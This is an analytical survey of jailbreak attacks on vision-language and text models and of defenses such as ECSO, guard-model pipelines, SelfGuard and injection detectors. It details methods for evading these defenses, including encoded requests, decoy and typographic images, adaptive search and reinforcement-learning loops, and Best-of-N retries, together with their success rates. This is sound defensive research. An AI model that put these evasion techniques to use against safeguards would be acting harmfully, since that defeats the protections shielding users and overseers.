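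Some published ECSO results come from an incomplete version of the method. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) tested ECSO without its self-check, on the grounds that any defense could include one. Those scores don't measure how well the original ECSO works, since the original replaces the image only when the self-check finds harm.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues tested ECSO against both FigStep and tuned noise in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (September 2026). In the noise attack, the prompt included eight sample exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, and the images carried noise tuned at ε = 16/255. The table compares ECSO with AdaShield, a defense that adds safety instructions to the prompt. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

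| Model | FigStep: no defense | FigStep: ECSO | FigStep: AdaShield | Noise: no defense | Noise: ECSO | Noise: AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28.0 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 67.6 | 41.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.0 | 14.0 | 8.5 | 57.7 | 31.3 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 11.5 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 51.9 | 29.3 | 34.7 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 17.5 | 12.5 | 9.8 | 51.3 | 29.5 | 34.2 |

On all four models, ECSO beat AdaShield against the noise attack but did worse than AdaShield against FigStep's printed requests. A comparison using only tuned noise would therefore have favored ECSO. But the noise attack also relied on the sample exchanges, so these results don't isolate the effect of noise.

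ECSO removed about a third of the successful FigStep attacks on Qwen3-VL-2B but only one in fifteen on Qwen3-VL-8B, where the success rate fell from 15.0% to 14.0%. That one-point drop may not be a real effect. The paper gives no error range for the FigStep results, and the standard deviation between runs in its other experiments was mostly one to three points.

These results are weaker than the drop from 51.9% to 9.7% that Gou and colleagues measured on LLaVA with printed words. One possible reason is that newer models already refuse most FigStep requests, and they don't classify the remaining harmful answers as harmful. The self-check would then pass those answers, and ECSO would never write a caption. Zhang and colleagues could have tested this explanation by reporting how often the check found harm, but they don't. They also found a larger drop in performance on ordinary tasks than the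 original paper did. ECSO lowered average scores by about 2.4 points on each of these models, more than any other defense they compared.

### A decoy image that switches the defense on

ECSO can also fail to run because a request has no image. Zhang, Guan and colleagues studied this case in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (August 2026). They encoded harmful requests in other forms, such as unfinished computer code or a formal logic problem. They entered each encoded request as text, either alone or with a decoy, an unrelated image that showed only a sentence describing a mountain landscape.

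Each figure below is a percentage of 100 requests. The code and logic columns give attack success rates with ECSO, first without an image and then with the decoy. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model refused without ECSO, before and after adding the decoy.

| Model | Code | Formal logic | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83 → 10 | 59 → 13 | 11 → 78 |
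| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68 → 21 | 55 → 26 | 11 → 21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79 → 32 | 67 → 27 | 22 → 79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 → 4 | 62 → 4 | 4 → 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 → 0 | 56 → 41 | 3 → 62 |

On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the code version succeeded 83% of the time both with no defense and with ECSO, so ECSO had no effect until the decoy was added. Without ECSO, the decoy changed attack success by only −9 to +1 points across the models. Claude's results for code are uninformative because Anthropic's own filter returned empty replies to most of those requests.

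The proposed cause is a branch in the process. If a request has no image, this version of ECSO returns the first answer without checking it. If the request includes any image, ECSO checks the first answer and, if it judges that answer harmful, replaces the image with a caption and answers again. The researchers call this a hypothesis because they can't inspect the commercial models, but ECSO, which they ran themselves, does have this branch, and their worked example describes it.

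Tests on tuned noise and on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep images could not reveal this gap, because every input in them includes an image. A defense can score well on all of them and still give no protection to a chatbot that also accepts plain text.

Two controls support the explanation. A blank white image worked nearly as well as the decoy, with ECSO cutting success on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 84% to 14%, so the content of the image hardly mattered. The effect also appeared on three open models run without outside moderation, so a hidden vendor filter can't be the only cause. With ECSO, the decoy lowered the success of the code version by 45 points on InternVL3 and 46 on Pixtral, but by only 13 on Qwen2.5-VL.

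### The plain request inside the defense

However, the size of the decoy effect is misleading. In the worked example, the researchers encoded the attacker's request for the first step but inserted the plain version into the later steps, so in the last step the model received an openly harmful question with an irrelevant caption, and it refused. A real defender would have only the encoded version.

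Members of the same group measured the consequences in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026). They scored the decoy effect twice for each of seven combinations of commercial model and encoding, once with the plain request in ECSO's later steps and once with only what the attacker had sent. The largest effect, on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with code, shrank from 63 points to a statistically insignificant 3. Three combinations kept a benefit of 15 to 27 points, and the other four showed no significant benefit.

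They had collected the two sets of results on different days, so they repeated four of the combinations with both versions in one run. The plain request still added 23 to 49 points to the apparent benefit. In a further experiment, all of this inflation came from the step that writes the second answer. Giving the plain request to the self-check made no difference.

The follow-up attributes the problem more to the software's structure than to carelessness. ECSO's published code uses a single field for the user's prompt in every step, so it cannot distinguish the attacker's wording from the request stored in the benchmark. The researchers found the same limitation in four other published testing programs.

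The blank-image and open-model controls could not reveal this error, because changing the image or the model leaves the plain request in place. They are still good evidence that an image makes the later steps run, but poor evidence that those steps would recognize an encoded request in real use.

ECSO looks less effective when tested against many attacks. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026), which reran CIDER, also tried its eleven attacks on ECSO. After the researchers removed the same error from their own tests, at least one attack succeeded for 86% of requests on Qwen2.5-VL with ECSO and 89% without it. On InternVL3, the figures were 95% with ECSO and 94% without it. If ECSO skips requests without images, it could not have stopped the five text-only attacks.

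### Costs and attacks on the re-check

In the corrected results, adding an image still helps the defender in some cases, whereas usually even a blank image can make a model less likely to refuse. But attaching a decoy to every request would be a bad policy, because the models then refused 20% to 79% of harmless requests. ECSO had little effect on this, since adding it with the decoy attached changed the refusal rate by at most 7 points.

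The decoy study tried attaching the decoy image only when a small model flagged a request as encoded. Refusals of harmless requests fell back to 5–11% on the three models tested. The small model flagged nearly all the code requests but only 12–16% of the formal-logic ones, so most formal-logic requests were sent without a decoy. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, formal-logic attacks succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 13% when every request had a decoy. A simpler fix would be to run the self-check on every answer, whether or not the request includes an image, though the study didn't test this.

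The researchers also attacked the re-check directly, using GPT-4o mini and 50 requests. One attack replaced the decoy with an image containing text meant to influence the model once it appeared in the caption. Another tried to make the first answer look harmless to the self-check. The code version succeeded 78% of the time with no defense and 6% with ECSO and the decoy. The misleading image raised the 6% to 24%, and the disguised answer raised it to 8%. Using both together succeeded only 2% of the time, because the model refused 46 of the 50 requests. With formal logic, no attack succeeded more than 12% of the time.

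The 24% is probably too high, since most of those answers were outlines of code with no harmful content. The study's four judges also disagreed by a factor of two to four on how many code answers counted as harmful, although all of them found that the decoy helped. A more serious problem is that the tests seem to have used the version of ECSO that received the plain request. An attack on the caption is unlikely to work if the final step already contains the harmful question in plain English, so the low success rates may be due more to that error than to ECSO. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who puts the encoded request in the image.

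## Benchmarks that run many attacks against the same defense

Published results for defenses such as ECSO are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks, models and judge. A benchmark tests several defenses with the same attacks, models and judge. It can show whether a defense that stops optimized image noise also stops harmful requests written as text in an image, if it includes both kinds of attack.

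### The gaps in MMJ-Bench

MMJ-Bench, the 2024 benchmark by Weng and colleagues, used 200 requests from HarmBench, six open models, six attacks and four defenses.

- VLGuard is a set of safety examples with images. The team fine-tuned four of the models on it, adding 5,000 ordinary examples so that the models wouldn't become overcautious.
- JailGuard rotates the image at random several times and compares the model's answers. If they differ too much, it refuses.
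- CIDER is the detector that looks for adversarial noise.
- AdaShield puts a safety instruction in front of the user's prompt. In the version shown below, a language model has refined that instruction.

The table gives average attack success rates in percent, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. (The paper prints 16.3 for JailGuard on HADES, but its results for the six models average 15.5.)

| Attack | What it uses | No defense | VLGuard | JailGuard | CIDER | AdaShield |
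|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | Printed request | 25.1 | 8.5 | 12.0 | not run | 0.9 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Generated scene, printed words | 22.2 | 7.5 | 11.7 | not run | 2.0 |
| HADES | Scene, printed words, tuned noise | 26.4 | 2.9 | 15.5 | not run | 2.8 |
| Qi's images, ε = 16/255 | Tuned noise | 36.5 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 4.3 | not run |
| Qi's images, ε = 64/255 | Tuned noise | 36.6 | 3.6 | 26.5 | 12.0 | not run |
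| Qi's images, no limit | Tuned noise | 39.8 | 2.6 | 25.9 | 2.8 | not run |
| ImgJP | Tuned noise | 42.1 | 2.3 | 20.8 | 2.7 | not run |
| AttackVLM | Noise tuned by querying the model | 38.1 | 0.8 | 19.6 | not run | not run |

CIDER wasn't tested on printed requests, and AdaShield was tested on noise only as part of HADES. Both did well on the attacks they were built for, but the table can't show whether they protect against others. The table also has no CIDER result for AttackVLM, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs and so would have tested CIDER on noise made without access to the model's gradients.

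VLGuard and JailGuard were both tested against every attack. JailGuard stopped about half of the successful FigStep and MM-SafetyBench attacks and between 28% and 51% of the successful noise attacks. VLGuard did much better on average. After fine-tuning, the two LLaVA models gave no harmful answers to any attack, but on Qwen-VL the success rate of FigStep fell only from 42% to 33%.

VLGuard's averages cover four models, while the other defenses' averages cover six, which distorts the comparison. Weng and colleagues rank defenses by how many points each takes off the average attack success rate, and by that measure CIDER beats VLGuard on three of the four noise tests they share. On the four models that both defenses protected, however, fewer attacks succeeded against VLGuard in all four tests. The gap was widest at ε = 64/255, where 3.6% of attacks succeeded against VLGuard and 9.1% against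 CIDER.

This is only weak evidence that VLGuard, which teaches a model to refuse rather than to resist noise, also protects against noise attacks, because the noise was weak. The team usually tuned Qi's images on one model and tried them on a different one, and on average they worked no better than a blank image, which drew harmful answers to 39.9% of requests under the same judge. The main exception was InstructBLIP, where noise at ε = 16/255 raised the rate from 10.5% with a blank image to 38%. But InstructBLIP is one of the two models without VLGuard results, because it has no official fine-tuning script. Nobody tuned noise against the fine-tuned models either.

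The defenses also differed in how much they lowered scores on MM-Vet, the set of ordinary image tasks. The average score fell from 29.8 to 19.4 with CIDER and to 18.4 with JailGuard. VLGuard and AdaShield hardly changed the average, although AdaShield halved LLaVA-1.5's score, from 30.6 to 15.2.

### How the judge changes the ranking

FigStep succeeded against undefended models 51.7% of the time when GPT-4 was the judge and 25.1% when HarmBench's classifier was, possibly because the two judges apply different criteria for success. Weng and colleagues showed GPT-4 only the answer and asked whether it contained unsafe content, while the classifier checks whether the answer carries out the request. They suspect that models often described the harmful words in the picture without acting on them, which GPT-4 would count as a success and the classifier might not.

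The two judges gave similar rates for tuned noise, with 46.1% and 42.1% for ImgJP. The choice of judge affects which kind of attack looks more dangerous. HADES was the strongest attack under GPT-4, at 54.1%, while ImgJP was the strongest under the classifier. The defense results use only the classifier, so the content-based attacks start from a lower rate than they would under GPT-4.

### Counting a request as broken if any attack works

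An attacker whose first method fails can try another. An average success rate across attacks ignores this. In *Blind, Not Weak*, the July 2026 study that reran CIDER, Zhang and colleagues count a request as broken if at least one attack in the suite draws a harmful answer. They borrowed the idea from AutoAttack, a 2020 suite of attacks on image classifiers.

any-attack success rate = (1/|B|) · Σ max sₐ(b), summed over the requests b in B, with the maximum over the attacks a in A

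Here B is the set of requests and A is the set of attacks. The value of sₐ(b) is 1 if attack a succeeds on request b and 0 if it fails, so the maximum is 1 if any attack succeeds.

Suppose a developer runs three attacks on ten requests, updates the defense, and runs them again.

| | Requests broken before the update | Requests broken after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
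| Attack B | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| Attack C | 4, 5 | 6 |
| Mean over attacks | 30% | 20% |
| Broken by any attack | 50% | 60% |

All three attacks became less effective, and their mean success rate fell by a third. But they now succeed on fewer of the same requests, so someone who can use all three gets harmful answers to six requests instead of five.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with SemanticSmooth, a defense that paraphrases the typed prompt several times, has the model answer each version, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. With five paraphrases, the mean success rate of eleven attacks was 23.5%. With ten, eight of the attacks succeeded less often and the mean fell to 22.0%, but the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 81% to 83%.

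The rise could easily be due to chance, so it is not evidence that extra paraphrases do harm. They protected four requests and exposed six others (p = 0.75), and rates on this model moved by up to 8 points between identical runs. The result does show that the mean can fall with no detectable benefit against an attacker who picks the best method for each request. Both means also look far less alarming than the number of requests that could be broken, which was more than 80 out of 100.

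Adding an attack to the suite can raise the any-attack rate but never lower it, so rates from suites of different sizes aren't comparable. The judge's mistakes also accumulate across attacks. If a judge wrongly counted 1% of safe answers as harmful, and its errors were independent, eleven attacks would give a perfectly safe model an any-attack rate of about 10%. When the researchers scored the same answers with a more lenient judge, the any-attack rates were up to 14 percentage points higher, but the ranking of the defenses stayed the same for every guard model.

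MMJ-Bench reports only averages, so its tables don't show how many requests would survive all six attacks. Calculating that number requires knowing which requests each attack broke.

### Eleven attacks on guard models

Zhang and colleagues used the any-attack rate to test five guard models in front of two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, with 100 requests from HarmBench. Five text attacks rewrite the request in set theory, formal logic, classical Chinese, computer code, or Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The other six attacks use the picture formats from the CIDER rerun, such as faint lettering or a grid of fragments.

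Four of the guards read only text. In the picture attacks, the typed text is usually a harmless instruction, so these guards detect nothing harmful. WildGuard, one of the four, blocked exactly 0% of the attacks in five of the six formats. The title calls such guards blind because they cannot see the pictures.

The researchers built a pipeline that gives the guard something to read.

1. The vision-language model transcribes any text in the image and adds a one-sentence description of everything else.
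2. The same model restates the whole request in plain English without answering it.
3. The guard reads the restatement and blocks the request if it looks harmful.
4. In a stricter version, the guard also reads the typed text and the transcription as they were before step 2, and blocks the request if either version looks harmful.
5. If the request passes, the model answers the original input.

When given the transcription directly, without the restatement, WildGuard blocked 92% of the picture attacks instead of 9%, but it also blocked 69% of harmless requests in picture form, up from 0%. The increase in blocked harmless requests was much smaller for Llama Guard 3, which blocked 70 percentage points more of the attacks and only 9 points more of the harmless requests.

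Each cell below gives the any-attack success rate on Qwen2.5-VL, followed by the share of harmless requests refused, both in percent. With no defense, the any-attack success rate was 89% and the model refused 26% of harmless requests.

| Guard | Guard alone | With steps 1 to 3 | With step 4 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77 / 48 | 68 / 62 | 43 / 83 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 / 49 | 68 / 62 | 50 / 83 |
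| GuardReasoner-VL (also reads images) | 84 / 65 | 71 / 59 | 63 / 85 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 / 29 | 78 / 33 | 49 / 36 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 / 44 | 81 / 47 | 58 / 62 |

No version is both safe and convenient. Llama Guard 3 with every step comes closest, but attackers could still succeed on about half the requests. InternVL3 refused 60% of the harmless requests even with no defense. Its lowest any-attack rate was 49%, with 89% of harmless requests refused. The refusal figures overstate what most users would experience, because the harmless requests come from a collection designed to sound dangerous. Each attack figure has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, so small differences between guards mean little.

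The restatement in step 2 unexpectedly made the code attack harder to detect. In this attack, the harmful words are data that a program puts together, so the restatement tends to describe an ordinary programming task. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of these attacks when it read the code but only 21% when it read the restatement. This drop is the main reason its any-attack rate rose from 66% to 78%, and why rereading the original text in step 4 helped so much.

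The code attack largely determines which part of the pipeline seems to work. With it in the suite, and after correcting for the number of comparisons, steps 1 to 3 produced no statistically reliable improvement for any of the ten pairs of guard and model, while step 4 did for eight. Without it, steps 1 to 3 produced a reliable improvement for nine pairs and step 4 for two. An any-attack rate is therefore sensitive to which attacks are included, even when the suite is fairly large.

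Zhang and colleagues also leave tuned noise off the list because it contains no readable request to recover. That is reasonable for their pipeline, but it means the suite would barely test a purifier's main purpose. Their study combined its attacks but ran only encoded requests. MMJ-Bench ran both kinds of attack but didn't combine them, so neither gives an any-attack rate that covers both noise and readable content.

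Running every attack on every defense showed which defenses complement each other. SemanticSmooth cut the code attack's success rate from 59% to 2%, since a summary of a program no longer runs, but raised the grid attack's from 34% to 51%. The pipeline with WildGuard had roughly the opposite strengths. Using the full pipeline first and then SemanticSmooth on whatever passed lowered the any-attack rate to 30%, the best result in the study, while refusals of harmless requests stayed at 84%. The researchers tested this combination with only one guard and one model.

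They also built an adaptive attacker that knew how the pipeline worked and rewrote each request up to eight times in response to refusals. Against WildGuard with steps 1 to 3, it succeeded on 38% of requests in one run and 31% in another, compared with 7% for the same approach without feedback. With step 4, it succeeded on 25%. In the 38% run, the attacker got some answer to 94% of its requests, but most of these answers were harmless because it had made the requests milder to get them past the guard. Letting it also choose a picture format made no clear difference. The adaptive attacker succeeded on fewer requests than the eleven fixed attacks did together, so a varied suite is still needed alongside an adaptive test.

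### Harmless inputs that look like attacks

A high detection rate means little if the detector is reacting to an attack's template rather than the request inside it. When Zhang and colleagues put harmless requests into the template of the code attack, Llama Guard 3 blocked 61% of them, compared with 10% in plain form. Its detection rate on the code attack must therefore be partly a reaction to the template.

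The team also made a mistake that shows how closely the harmless inputs have to match the attacks. In one version of the harmless set, they left the request in the typed text as well as in the picture, while the typed text in the attacks held only a neutral instruction. A text-only guard blocked 74% of those harmless inputs, but none after the team removed the typed request.

This kind of error is easy to make with picture attacks because researchers often compare them with ordinary photographs. Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the detector in *SelfGuard* without any real attacks. Instead, they altered harmless image-question pairs by mismatching the image and question, inserting harmful concepts, or adding manipulative formatting. SelfGuard learns to score each kind of departure from normal input and adds up the scores. In the main tests, as in those of several earlier detectors,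 the harmless inputs came from MM-Vet, while many of the attacks were pictures of text.

To check whether SelfGuard was only recognizing pictures of text, the team ran a matched control. They took 250 harmful images from FigStep, varied the font, size and color, and covered parts of the text. They then rendered 250 harmless requests in the same style, with the same variations, using XSTest, a set designed to catch models that refuse too readily. The table gives AUROC scores for both comparisons. JailDAM compares an input with a stored list of harmful concepts, and HiddenDetect, discussed earlier as an alternative to CIDER, uses the model's internal activity.

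| Detector | Harmless inputs from MM-Vet | Harmless requests drawn as text |
|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| HiddenDetect, 13B model | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| JailDAM | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| HiddenDetect, 7B model | 0.81 | 0.17 |

AUROC is the share of harmful-harmless pairs that a detector ranks correctly, and the control has 250 × 250 = 62,500 such pairs. SelfGuard scored 0.998, so it got about 125 of them wrong. JailDAM's 0.54 is little better than guessing. The smaller version of HiddenDetect scored 0.17, so it rated the harmless picture as more suspicious in 83% of pairs.

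The larger version of HiddenDetect looks excellent in the usual comparison, where it scores 0.97. Its drop to 0.59 suggests it was mostly separating pictures of text from other inputs. An operator who relied on the higher score might install a detector that blocks receipts and screenshots almost as often as attacks.

SelfGuard's score is strong evidence that it doesn't depend on fonts or blurry lettering, but the harmless and harmful examples may have differed in their typed text. Jing and colleagues paired each harmless image with a short typed instruction to answer the question in the image. They don't say whether the harmful images had the same instruction. If those images kept FigStep's usual text, which asks the model to fill in a list, a detector could tell the groups apart without looking at the images. Repeating the test with identical typed text would show whether this affected the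 score.

Another of their tests gives some reason to doubt SelfGuard's nearly perfect score on XSTest, whose harmless requests also tend to contain alarming words. When the team added such words to harmless questions about photographs, SelfGuard wrongly flagged 18% of them, though this was far better than the 45% to 82% for the other three detectors.

AUROC also doesn't show where an operator should set the threshold. In a test that included harmless but unusual inputs, such as very long questions, SelfGuard caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless inputs. At those rates, if one input in a thousand were an attack, SelfGuard would raise about 200 false alarms for every attack it caught.

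SelfGuard also detected tuned noise well, with AUROC scores of 0.96 to 0.999 on images made with Qi and colleagues' method, although it was not trained on such images. On pairs of text and image that are harmless separately but unsafe together, it scored 0.85, while the other three detectors scored 0.40 to 0.66. It thus handled a wider range of attacks than CIDER or AdaShield did in MMJ-Bench. But the noise was tuned to attack the vision-language models, not SelfGuard, and Jing and colleagues leave to future work attacks that tune image and text together against the detector.

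## Twelve defenses attacked by search, learning and people

An attacker without gradients can still try an input, look at the answer and use it to choose a better input. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defenses with automated search, reinforcement learning, gradients and a public contest. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the designers had reported success rates near zero. Two members of the team, Carlini and Tramèr, had already broken many of the image-classifier defenses described earlier. The team presented the study at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2026.

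All twelve defenses protect text models, so the study is only indirect evidence about images. But gradients have always been a poor guide for attacking text, as they are for attacking images through a captioning defense. The researchers call gradient attacks on text unreliable and tried them against only one of the twelve defenses. Their results therefore show how much an attacker can achieve without good gradients.

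### A loop that needs only a score

The attacks all repeat four steps.

1. Propose some candidate inputs.
2. Score each one by sending it to the defended system and rating the result.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the method of proposing candidates, using what the scores revealed.

None of these steps requires the model's weights. But the attacker needs a score that distinguishes near misses from attempts that were nowhere close, because recording only success or failure gives no guidance until an attempt succeeds.

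Some systems reveal the probability of each possible next word, which gives attackers a good way to score prompts. Suppose a model gives a compliant opening word a 0.1% chance, and a change to the prompt raises this to 0.4%. The model will almost certainly still refuse, but the attacker knows the change helped. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* describes an attack that makes random changes to part of the prompt to raise this probability. With GPT-4 as the judge, it succeeded on 100% of requests for many models, including GPT-4o and a model trained to resist gradient-tuned text. Claude models didn't reveal these probabilities, but other methods reached 100% on them too.

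If a system returns only text, another language model can grade that text. In the search attack by Nasr and colleagues, one model writes new candidates after reading about earlier attempts, and a second rates each result from 1 to 10. Their reinforcement learning attack adjusts the attacking model's weights so that it produces inputs that score better. For the jailbreak defenses, the score included the target model's output probabilities, so someone using an ordinary chatbot couldn't copy that attack exactly.

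### Results by defense and by model

Only two of the twelve defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten address prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as an email or web page.

RPO adds a safety prompt optimized against known attacks. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time and gradient-based attacks 96%, so access to gradients gave the attacker no advantage. Circuit Breakers trains the model on examples of attacks, and reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against it every time.

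Two of the injection defenses change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses, while search-based attacks succeeded more than 95%.

Those figures depend heavily on the underlying model. The table gives success rates in percent on simulated office tasks, first for the fixed attack and then for search. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors for injected instructions. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions.

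| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 |
| Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 |
| MELON | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, while search succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time. Any defense added to that model would have appeared perfect in a test that used only the fixed attack.

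The researchers conclude that the two prompting defenses add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results well, but on GPT-5 Mini, search succeeded 47% of the time with Spotlighting and 75% without it. The gap could be due to chance, because the search ran only once per task and its results varied a lot between runs. Repeating the search would show whether Spotlighting gives that model some protection.

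PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the model completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% with no defense.

On Llama 3.3 70B, search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacking model wasn't told how the defense works and 95% of the time when it was. Only the second attack is adaptive in the 2018 sense, which requires knowing the defense.

The success rates can't be used to rank the twelve defenses because the tasks, attacks and definitions of success differ. Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defense's original test and chose whichever attack they expected to work best. They checked the successful attacks by hand.

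### The contest

More than 500 people entered the online contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge, they tried to mislead a simulated agent with injected text. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. Successful attacks earned more points if they were shorter, so people kept refining ones that already worked.

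At least one person beat each challenge. Of 29 scenarios that the search attack also tried, people collectively beat all 29, while the search beat 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario that the search attempted once. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best beat 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

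A defense can stop most people while a few still get through. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. That large reduction is reassuring if most attackers are unskilled and give up easily, but less so if successful attacks spread online, where anyone can reuse them.

### From text to images

The same loop could propose images. A purifier or captioner may block the gradient, but the attacker can still score the system's answers, which is the main reason to expect search to work against these defenses.

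The success rates may not carry over to defenses that purify or caption images. A purifier's randomness would make the scores less consistent, and a captioner would discard many of the changes an attacker might try. The closest result so far comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose adaptive attacker got past their transcription-based defense on about a third of requests. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate combined image and text attacks. These succeeded 82.0% of the time on undefended GPT-4o and 49% to 64% of the time under four defenses.

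A much cruder method also works on images. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) put the text of a harmful request in an image and sent it repeatedly, with random changes to features such as the text's font, color and position, until the model gave a harmful answer or the tries ran out. Unlike the four-step loop, this method doesn't use the results of earlier tries to choose the next one.

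The tests covered 159 requests from HarmBench, with up to 7,200 tries each. The models are now old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Requests that drew a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% |

The random changes were important. Sending Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same plain picture of each request 500 times produced no harmful answers. But the successful pictures weren't reliable jailbreaks, and worked only about 25% of the time when sent again. The method seems to exploit randomness in the model's behavior more than any particular font or color.

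### How success grows with the number of tries

Hughes and colleagues report more detailed results for typed requests, where the random changes affect spelling and capitalization. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded within a given number of tries.

| Tries per request | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41.8 | 33.5 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 49.4 | 41.2 | 11.1 |
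| 1,000 | 74.4 | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| 10,000 | 88.7 | 78.0 | 49.7 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer 0.6% of the time when each request was sent once and unchanged, and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. A test with one try per request would have made both models look almost perfectly safe.

The growth roughly follows a power law:

−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. A tester can measure the success rate over a few tries and use the curve to estimate it for more. For images, forecasts from the first 1,000 tries differed from the actual success rate at 7,200 by an average of 6.3 percentage points.

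Attacks that learn from earlier tries can do much better than random variation. Random variation broke a model protected by Circuit Breakers on 52% of text requests after 10,000 tries, while the reinforcement learning attack of Nasr and colleagues reached 100%. Both attacks were tested on requests from HarmBench, but the two tests measured success differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

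### Why tries are not independent

If every try has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of N tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries is about 60%, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. After 392 tries it is 98%, according to Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They chose 392 because an earlier study had given its own attack that many responses per request and a rival attack only one. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for the rival, and concluded that its attack was more effective, but the unequal number of tries could account for much of the difference.

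Real requests vary in difficulty, so we can't put the average one-try rate into this formula. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets p vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. The table compares three hypothetical systems that all have a one-try success rate of 1%.

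| Chance of success per try | After 90 tries | After 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 60% | nearly 100% |
| Varies, with most requests close to 0% (beta distribution, parameters 0.1 and 9.9) | 21% | 48% |
| 50% for two requests in every hundred, 0% for the rest | 2% | 2% |

A one-try test can't distinguish these systems, although an attacker with 7,200 tries would break almost everything on one and almost nothing on another.

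Best-of-N looks more like the middle row. GPT-4o resisted 44% of the image requests through 7,200 tries each, which would be practically impossible if every try had an independent 1% chance of success. Hughes and colleagues also found that the same text requests tended to be hardest across models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

Chouldechova and colleagues changed the spread of difficulty across requests by raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. The average one-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

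The tries must also differ from one another. If a system returns the same answer every time, an attacker gets only one real try, however often they ask. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends reporting the number of distinct responses divided by the number of tries. In a search loop, each candidate builds on earlier ones by design, so the tries depend on each other and the chance of success changes along the way.

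*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every try succeeds. If a picture works 25% of the time, independently on each try, it has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding all five times. The stricter count is useful for measuring an attack's reliability, but it is a poor measure of safety because one harmful answer may be all the attacker wants.

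### Limits on the number of tries

Thousands of harmful requests from one account should be easy to notice, and a provider can suspend the account. Nasr and colleagues assume a large computing budget because they want to know whether a defense can fail, not how much computation that takes. Neither they nor Hughes and colleagues test against a provider that bans accounts, so the published attack success rates may overstate the danger to a closely monitored service.

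But many attacks succeed in far fewer tries than the maximum. The search attack usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, its successful runs needed a median of 13 queries with no defense, 14 with either prompting defense and 46 with PIGuard. In the Best-of-N text tests on Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the successes came within the first 100 of 10,000 tries.

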